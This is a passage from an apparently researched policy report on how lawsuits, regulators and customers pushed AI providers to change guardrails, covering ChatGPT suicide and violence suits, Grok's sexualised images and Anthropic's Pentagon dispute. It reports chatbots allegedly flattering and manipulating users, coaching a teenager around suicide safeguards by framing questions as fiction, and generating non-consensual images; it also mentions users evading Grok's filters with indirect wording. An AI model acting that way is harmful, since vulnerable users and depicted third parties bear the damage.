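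Much of the case concerns what OpenAI could have done. According to the parents, its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but nobody stopped the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If so, the parents can argue that OpenAI chose not to use a guardrail it already had.

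In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its guardrails on self-harm. They described two changes to the written rules that OpenAI uses to train its models:

- In 2022 the rules told the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI told it not to change the subject or end the conversation.
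- In February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of forbidden content and told the model to take care in risky situations.

The family says that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, and that OpenAI wanted users to spend more time with its product. They now accuse the company of intentional misconduct, not just recklessness.

OpenAI denied liability in its formal answer in November 2025. It said that GPT-4o had gone through mental health testing before release, and that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It blamed his death on his "misuse" of the product, because its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from getting around its safety measures. It also said that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT. The family reply that ChatGPT itself had told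 Adam it could answer questions about suicide if they were for a story.

OpenAI had published most of the wording in question, so the dispute is mainly about why it changed the rules and what the change caused. A rule against ending the conversation doesn't prove a commercial motive, since abruptly refusing to talk to someone in crisis can also be dangerous. Internal messages about the decision would be much better evidence, and the family can demand them if the case goes ahead.

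OpenAI's behaviour after the suit suggests that customers influence this kind of guardrail. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, that this had made it less enjoyable for many users, and that OpenAI would relax the restrictions now that it had better tools.

### The California cases

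Other families soon sued OpenAI, as the Raines had. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune, 2025).

The lawyers then asked for one judge to handle these seven cases and *Raine* together. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request on 3 February and added four newer cases, forming proceeding No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, which delayed the Raines' case even though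 they had sued first.

Coordinating the cases lets the families share the expense of expert witnesses and of examining OpenAI's records, which makes it easier to bring a case that would be too expensive for one family alone. It also helps OpenAI avoid conflicting rulings, but a loss on a shared question, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, would affect every case.

Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers on 4 August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits. The judge had apparently not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether the families' claims are legally valid.

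Families have also sued over other kinds of harm and sued other providers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a suit alleging that a student died of an overdose after ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug. In March 2026 the law firm Edelson PC (2026), which also represents the Raines, filed the first wrongful death suit over Google's Gemini, on behalf of the father of a 36-year-old man who died by suicide.

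### The state suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants the court to hold Altman personally liable, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints, because the states share lawyers. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

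Some of the claims go beyond harm to users. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that its AI agents may commit computer crimes. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Some states also want to restrict self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values.

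Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). British Columbia had sued in September.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that policy should cover the whole industry rather than one company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and that seven of the eight are Republicans. It also reports that the same approach won $942 million from Meta. That is more than 900 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53, so providers may worry more about ordinary consumer law than about a law written for AI.

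### What changed after the suits

The table sets the main changes beside the suits that came before them and the other reasons a company may have had.

| Date | Change | Earlier suits | Stated reason or earlier work | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds warnings and reminders of time spent | *Garcia*, filed the same week | Said it had expanded its safety work over six months | Press coverage of the death |
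| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | *Raine*, five weeks earlier | Announced plans on the day of the suit, citing recent "heartbreaking cases" | Questions from state officials whose consent it needed to restructure |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | *Garcia* and other family suits | Cited press reports and regulators' questions | SB 243 and a bill in the Senate |
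| December 2025 | OpenAI adds rules for how models treat under-18s | Seven suits in November | Said teenagers have different developmental needs | SB 243 took effect two weeks later |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | The same suits | Announced in September 2025 | Plans to allow sexual content for adults |
| During 2026 | Adults can name a trusted contact for OpenAI to alert in a crisis | More suits over adults' deaths | OpenAI had raised the idea on the day of *Raine* | Advice from clinicians |
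| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida, two months earlier | Extends earlier teen settings and parental controls | States' settlement with Meta the same month |

ChatGPT's parental controls are the change that lawsuits most likely influenced. OpenAI described its plans for them on the day the Raines sued, said that recent cases had led it to speak sooner, and released the controls about a month later. It can't have devised the whole plan in a day, and it had announced break reminders three weeks before the suit. But it had offered ChatGPT for almost three years without parental controls, so the suit probably made it release them sooner.

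The evidence that lawsuits caused the later changes is weaker. OpenAI's rules for teenagers came just before a California law that required some similar protections, although the law alone doesn't explain why OpenAI applied them outside the state. Estimating users' ages also had a commercial use. Altman had said in October 2025 that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults, and to do that safely the company had to know which users were children.

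Character.AI made the most expensive change when it ended chats, its main product, for teenagers. The families' lawsuits were still pending, and the change reduced the risk of new claims. The company mentioned regulators and the press as reasons, not the lawsuits, but a company defending a lawsuit has a good reason not to say that the lawsuit persuaded it.

A lawsuit can put pressure on a whole industry, including companies that haven't been sued, which makes its effect harder to measure. Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use its consumer app and had not faced a comparable suit when, in December 2025, it described a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and directs users to support. It may have acted out of concern for its users, or it may have learned from its competitors' legal trouble.

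### Whether the changes reduced harm

OpenAI has published figures on how its models respond to people in distress, but apparently none on whether fewer users come to harm. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. An updated version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

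The rate of bad responses fell from 23% to 9%, but OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the conversations, and a better response doesn't necessarily prevent a death. Suicide is rare in any one group of users and has many causes, so OpenAI would need data from health services to detect an effect. It introduced some features in different countries at different times, so researchers could compare those countries if it shared the dates and usage figures.

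The newest suits suggest that serious failures may have continued. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, rules for under-18s and age estimation. His family allege that ChatGPT romanticised death, helped him schedule posts to appear after he died, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father told Focal News, "We were not worried." Parents who aren't worried have little reason to set up parental controls, so this guardrail may miss many of the families who need it.

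One case isn't enough to tell whether such failures became rarer, and no court has tested the family's account yet. The case does raise the question of whether OpenAI's systems had identified Mathias as a minor. If they had, the rules for teenagers failed; otherwise, the age estimate failed and the company would need to fix that instead.

### Violence against others and what the provider knew

Of these lawsuits, those over violence are the closest to misuse cases, because the victims never agreed to use the chatbot. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Police said her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

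Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that case. He decided only that it could proceed alongside the state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* explains that the two cases allege different harms. Nothing in the ruling suggests that OpenAI is liable.

In another suit, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company also raises a free speech defense, which the widow disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

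It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it didn't know a user was dangerous when its own systems have flagged him. In April 2026 a woman identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her while it fed his delusions. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system disabled his account in August 2025 for activity involving mass-casualty weapons, and an employee reviewed and restored it the next day. She also alleges that OpenAI did too little when she reported him in November.

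*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment. The usual example is someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. Doe has to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that the man was dangerous. OpenAI's weapons flag is important evidence for her, although it doesn't necessarily show that he was a danger to her.

The case also produced a rare court order about a guardrail. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing on 6 May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. OpenAI had already suspended the account before the order.

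Monitoring is also central to seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The company banned the account months before the shooting but did not tell the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The families argue that telling the police could have prevented the deaths.

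Later in February, OpenAI changed its rules for contacting the police, after newspapers revealed the ban and Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. The families didn't sue until 29 April, so their suits can't have caused this change, although OpenAI may well have expected them.

Flags like these give plaintiffs evidence of what a provider knew, so providers have another reason to monitor less. Monitoring less would not remove the legal risk entirely, because a court can also consider what the company should have known. The Raines, for instance, criticise OpenAI both for failing to act on its flags and for failing to use technology it had. A provider can instead ban or report more people, but most of them may be harmless.

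Suppose one in every million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users is planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one harmless user in 10,000 would flag 630 attackers and about 70,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If a provider reported every flag, police would have to investigate many harmless users, such as novelists, worried relatives and angry teenagers. If it employs people to review the flags first, as OpenAI allegedly did in Doe's case, it will be responsible for their mistakes.

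### Whether a later guardrail proves fault

A provider might also hesitate to add a guardrail after a death because the change could look like an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this fear. A plaintiff generally can't use a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. Without this rule, a company might leave a danger in place to protect its position in court. The plaintiff can still use the measure for another purpose, such as showing that it was possible if the company denies this.

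California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, reasoning that a company that sells in large numbers will fix a dangerous product anyway to avoid many more lawsuits. A San Francisco jury could therefore hear about the parental controls if Schulman treats ChatGPT as a product and allows the strict liability claims to go ahead. If only negligence claims remain, the rule would usually keep that evidence out.

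Neither rule excludes evidence of a measure that already existed when the harm occurred. OpenAI introduced parental controls five months after Adam Raine's death but seven months before Mathias Habib's. The Habib family can therefore cite the controls to argue that the company understood the danger to teenagers and still didn't do enough.

### Which harms reach court

The families who sue usually know who died and which chatbot they used, and they often have the full conversation. A law journal article, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), calls the messages in the *Raine*, Shamblin and Soelberg cases "striking". Lawyers can use such messages as evidence before the company has handed over anything, and journalists can quote them. The damages for a death are also large enough to justify years of legal work.

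These cases are a small and unusual sample of users' experiences. OpenAI's estimate implies that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats, while the California proceeding contains 33 suits. Someone whose anxiety slowly worsens, or who makes a poor decision on bad advice, may never blame the chatbot. The lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot helped, some of whom a stricter guardrail might harm.

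Victims of misuse, such as the hospital, rarely know which model the criminal used. The violence cases are exceptions because police or journalists connected a named attacker to ChatGPT.

State attorneys general can fill part of this gap, since they can sue over misleading safety claims without identifying every victim. Their complaints still focus mostly on children, suicide and violence, which voters and judges easily understand. Nobody can sue over a biological attack that hasn't happened, so these lawsuits have given providers much more reason to build crisis alerts and teen accounts than to build the biology filters that Anthropic put on Fable 5.

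## How regulators and the public pressed xAI over Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X publicly asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in other people's photos, and Grok posted the altered images in reply. Unlike in most cases of misuse, victims, journalists and regulators could see who had made the requests and what the model had produced. X and xAI, which share an owner, restricted the tool within about two weeks. xAI had advertised Grok's looser limits, so it is unlikely to have restricted the tool out of caution.

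### What Grok allowed

In August 2025, xAI gave Grok's website a "Spicy Mode" that could generate adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had said Grok might allow as much nudity as an R-rated film.

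People on X could also use Grok by mentioning it in a reply to someone's post. During December, more and more of them asked it to edit images of women to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. The Independent reported that X made this easier on 29 December with a feature for altering real photos.

Users didn't need a jailbreak to get sexualised images from Grok. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first large study of the images, describes teenagers who posted photos of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users replied asking Grok to put the same girl in a tiny bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok complied. In 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok, for images or anything else, the person writing to it was not the author of the original post. The people in the photos were therefore mostly third parties to the transaction, while the customer got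 what they had asked for.

### How researchers measured the scale

On 2 January, Bouchaud, who works for AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the previous eight days. A language model classified at least a quarter of them as requests for an image. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users over the same days, and used one of Google's Gemini models to record each person's apparent age, gender and clothing. In 53% of the images, people wore minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

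About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualised. Bouchaud reviewed them by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. These figures cover only the collected images, and Bouchaud did not use them to estimate a total for X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December, or 190 a minute. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced there in that period and, with help from an AI model, classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the 12,995 figure. The group's definition of sexualised was broad and included images of people in swimwear or underwear.

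The group's best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is much less certain. It rests on 101 images in the sample, each representing about 230 on X. Even if the group classified every image correctly, the true number could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the group itself calls the figure an estimate. It is not a minimum, although Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok made "at least" that many.

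The New York Times (2026) estimated a lower total of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or at least 41% of what Grok posted. Its reporters ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper left out men and children and called its estimate conservative, which probably explains most of the difference. Neither total separates images made without consent from the rest.

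### Which guardrail followed which pressure

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January 2026, after two members of parliament raised the matter. Musk answered the next day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He put the responsibility on users and did not promise to change the model.

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain what it had done to protect people in Britain. On Thursday, the European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep its internal records about Grok. On Friday, X limited image generation to paying subscribers.

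Ofcom opened a formal investigation the following Monday. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. On 14 January, California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI. The same day, or on 15 January by some accounts, X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from undressing people in photos. X also said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such pictures are illegal.

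| Guardrail | Date | Pressure shortly before | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only paying users of X can generate images | 9 January | French investigation | 7 |
| | | Ofcom's first contact | 4 |
| | | Commission's order to keep records | 1 |
| Grok's account on X stops undressing people in photos, with further blocks in some countries | 14 January | Ofcom's formal investigation | 2 |
| | | Blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia | 2 or more |
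| | | California's investigation | 0 |
| X closes a gap in its age checks for pornography | By 14 October | Ofcom's questions about the gap | Not published |

The subscription rule was a weak guardrail. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22% of the images before the rule and virtually all of them afterwards. If no free users had started to pay, the number of images would have fallen by about 78%, and X would have had payment details for the people who remained. But anyone willing to pay could still use Grok to undress strangers in images, and X earned money from each new subscriber.

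The technical measures had more effect than the subscription rule. AI Forensics sampled Grok's images again on 13 and 14 January and found people in minimal clothing in fewer than 10% of them, down from about half. Most of that sample predated X's announcement of the measures, so X had probably begun tightening its filters earlier. The subscription rule can't easily explain the fall, because subscribers would have had to want very different images from other users.

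X could also have banned the worst offenders. The Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, found that a small number of accounts were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse on 7 January. Its analysts could work out at least partial locations for 20 of them from public data, and X had far more information.

It is hard to say which pressure mattered most, because so much of it came within ten days. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* attributes the move beyond the subscription rule to European regulators. The country-specific blocks support this, since they followed national law while the bad publicity was worldwide. X also fixed Grok on its own network but left similar functions open on Grok's website and app, which British and EU platform rules mostly didn't cover. Legal pressure could explain that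 choice, but so could embarrassment, because the pictures on X were the ones everybody could see.

Regulators may have protected people outside their own countries. Ofcom said that British law doesn't require a platform to change what people see elsewhere, but the new limits on editing photos also applied in the United States, where Grok had kept running "with limited government intervention", according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

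Other companies could have pressed X much harder than they did. On 9 January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available. Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw from a platform, but it has not announced such a request against X. The governments that blocked Grok did threaten its business directly, and some lifted their bans after new safety measures, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). Lifting a ban when a guardrail is introduced rewards the provider immediately, whereas a fine may come years later.

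### Whether the restrictions held

On X, the January measures worked for the most obvious requests. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reported that Grok then largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Removing the existing pictures took longer. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X on 15 January. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after X deleted the posts.

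Outside X, Grok changed much less. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from the separate Grok service and found that most of the content showed nudity or sex, including fake images of politicians. On 20 January, AI Forensics could still get Grok to make sexualised images of people. Reuters also tested the chatbot after the restrictions and found that it still made sexualised images, even when reporters told it that the subject had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). A model trained to take consent into account should have refused such a request, though a filter for particular words or clothes might miss it.

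In June 2026 the magazine *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, including some of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some were stylised and others looked like photographs. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that users had learned to describe scenes indirectly to get past the filters, and that guides to such workarounds were circulating openly. Some of the images were taken down after *Wired* asked about them, but its findings can't show how common such images were or whether their number had fallen since January.

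Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings the same month that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in proper safeguards from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked. By September, Grok was under tighter control, but *The New York Times* and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection still found child sexual abuse material on X, as PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak* reported. Much of the problem is X's failure to moderate what users upload, which a better filter on Grok would not fix.

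In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In an update on 14 October, Ofcom said it had found that accounts without a verified age could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography on X. The fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that started the case. X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside its inquiry into X's duties to protect children without deciding whether X had broken them.

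### The investigations in December 2026

By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had fined X or xAI over the Grok images. Before fining X, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let X respond, and it had not yet issued one. The News International described the October update as the start of a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) is more cautious and says the regulator is still gathering evidence about illegal content. Ofcom can move faster against smaller targets, and by January it had fined a nudification site for poor age checks.

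The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. An official told reporters that X's measures so far had not convinced the Commission. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report beforehand. X could therefore have broken the law by skipping the assessment, even if its filters later worked perfectly.

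Vergnolle, who has studied X's risk reports, thinks the company is vulnerable on this point. X had published three annual reports under the Digital Services Act, and none of them mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. AI Forensics suggests that the EU's AI Office could also investigate whether xAI kept the commitment it made when it signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which was to identify risks that include child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The new nudification ban may also apply to Grok's separate app, which the Digital Services Act did not cover in January.

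Data protection regulators in Britain and Ireland have also opened investigations. The British regulator is examining whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images.

The Commission has fined X €120 million, but for other violations, including misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A provider with US government support may expect European penalties to be smaller or later. In January the threat of a penalty was enough to change Grok, but it may be less effective next time if the investigations end without one.

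### The lawsuits and the companies' replies

Ashley St. Clair, a former partner of Musk and the mother of one of his children, sued xAI in January over deepfakes of her. Three teenagers in Tennessee later sued over sexual images, including some that abusers had made from one girl's yearbook and homecoming photos. In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk denied knowing of "any naked underage images" made by Grok.

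In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI. They allege that it misled consumers about safety and gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. Virginia alleges in its complaint that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The company responded with a long statement about protecting children. Its tone was much more serious than Musk's first reaction in January, when he laughed at the images.

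Almost all of these suits came after the January restrictions and so can't have caused them, though they could help keep the restrictions in place. SpaceX has set aside money for litigation, which suggests that it expects such suits to be expensive, although the money also covers unrelated cases.

The companies have consistently blamed users. xAI's terms say that users "own and are responsible for" what Grok produces. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI sued a user in July over sexual images of children made with Grok, while being sued over such images itself. People who request illegal images bear responsibility for them, and the threat of a lawsuit may deter some. But AI Forensics argues that xAI could have foreseen the harm, since Grok made the images in response to simple requests. By Calabresi's test, xAI was also much better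 placed to prevent the harm than the thousands of women who had posted ordinary photos.

### Reasons to keep the limits loose

Internal documents suggest that xAI devoted few resources to prevention. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms, had two or three people for most of 2025. Other staff may have worked on filters, but a team of that size could hardly have tested an image tool that later produced millions of pictures in days.

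The scandal may even have brought in business. Musk praised a jump in X's user growth while the images were spreading. Vergnolle also cites a March 2026 *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. That suspicion is unproven, and the new users could have come to read about the scandal.

Investors did not visibly punish xAI. The company announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, the day after Ofcom first contacted it, and SpaceX bought it about four weeks later. The investors had probably agreed to the funding before the scandal grew, so the round doesn't show that they approved of the images. Internal messages about why xAI set the limits where it did, or data on whether new users subscribed and stayed, would be better evidence. Prosecutors and the suing states may be able to obtain both.

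If the images did attract customers, bad publicity could have encouraged xAI to keep its safeguards weak. A company that sells itself as less restricted may gain users each time critics complain that it has too few limits. Criticism threatens it less than it would a company that serves banks and hospitals, so regulators have to apply more of the pressure. This may be why X first chose a subscription rule that kept the product available to paying customers.

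### Other image tools in the same weeks

OpenAI and Google also offered powerful image tools in January 2026. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* says that large-scale abuse of these tools was far less visible. ChatGPT screened requests before generating an image. Google prohibited sexually explicit content in its tool, Nano Banana, and embedded a watermark in each picture. Both companies faced broadly the same laws as xAI, so the law alone can't explain why xAI lacked guardrails that its competitors already had.

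The comparison may miss some abuse of ChatGPT and Nano Banana, because those tools usually show an image only to the person who asked for it, whereas Grok published its images on a social network. A fair test would send the same requests to all three tools and count the refusals.

Competitors' guardrails, and the speed with which X's own filters took effect, show that xAI could have prevented much of the harm with existing technology. Regulators could demand a fix quickly because that technology existed, the images were public and many of them were clearly illegal. A cyberattack on a hospital gives regulators none of this visible evidence, and a filter that catches it without blocking security testers is much harder to build.

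Grok is also an unusual case, famous because it went so badly. It shows that outside pressure can change a reluctant provider's product within days, but not how often this happens. To find that out, researchers would also need to study regulators' private complaints and scandals after which the provider changed nothing.

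## How consumers, businesses and the Pentagon have used their buying power

In January 2026, while regulators pressed X to restrict Grok, the US Department of War (the Pentagon) was pressing Anthropic to remove restrictions on its Claude models. As a customer, the Pentagon could threaten to take its business elsewhere. Anthropic gave way on most points but refused to move on two. Within days it had lost the Pentagon's business and gained many new app users. Private sales talks rarely leave a public record, but this dispute ended in court, and the evidence shows how buyers can press a provider to loosen or tighten its guardrails.

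### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic had loosened its rules for them well before the dispute, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. Its terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision.

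Only the contract enforced these two bans. The Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, on systems where Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. To win this customer, the company had given up most of the control that a provider normally has over a hosted model.

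In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put a similar term in every contract for AI services. In a speech quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Think About the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*, he said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

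Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also argued that surveillance law predates AI, so it could permit uses that legislators never considered. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the government needs. Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. More than an hour before Friday's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

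### What the label means and what it cost

Congress created the label so that agencies could keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of their systems. The Pentagon relied on two laws. One, which applies to national security systems, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Under either law, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier and stop its contractors from using that supplier on the work the law covers.

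The Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost was small relative to the company's revenue. The 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter. That is roughly 0.15% of the $16.8 billion in revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026.

The threat to its other business was much larger. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if the full ban stood, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and that its total 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

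Anthropic prepared this estimate for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress the damage. The estimate also assumed that the harshest measures would survive. Government lawyers soon narrowed them in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on a law firm's website. Companies choosing a model to buy in early March did not know this, and many may have preferred to avoid the dispute altogether.

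The Pentagon depended on Anthropic too. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and his order gave the military six months to replace it. On 4 March, a day after he signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model with advanced cyber abilities. A provider can refuse more of a buyer's demands when the buyer badly wants its model and can't easily replace it.

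### OpenAI's replacement deal

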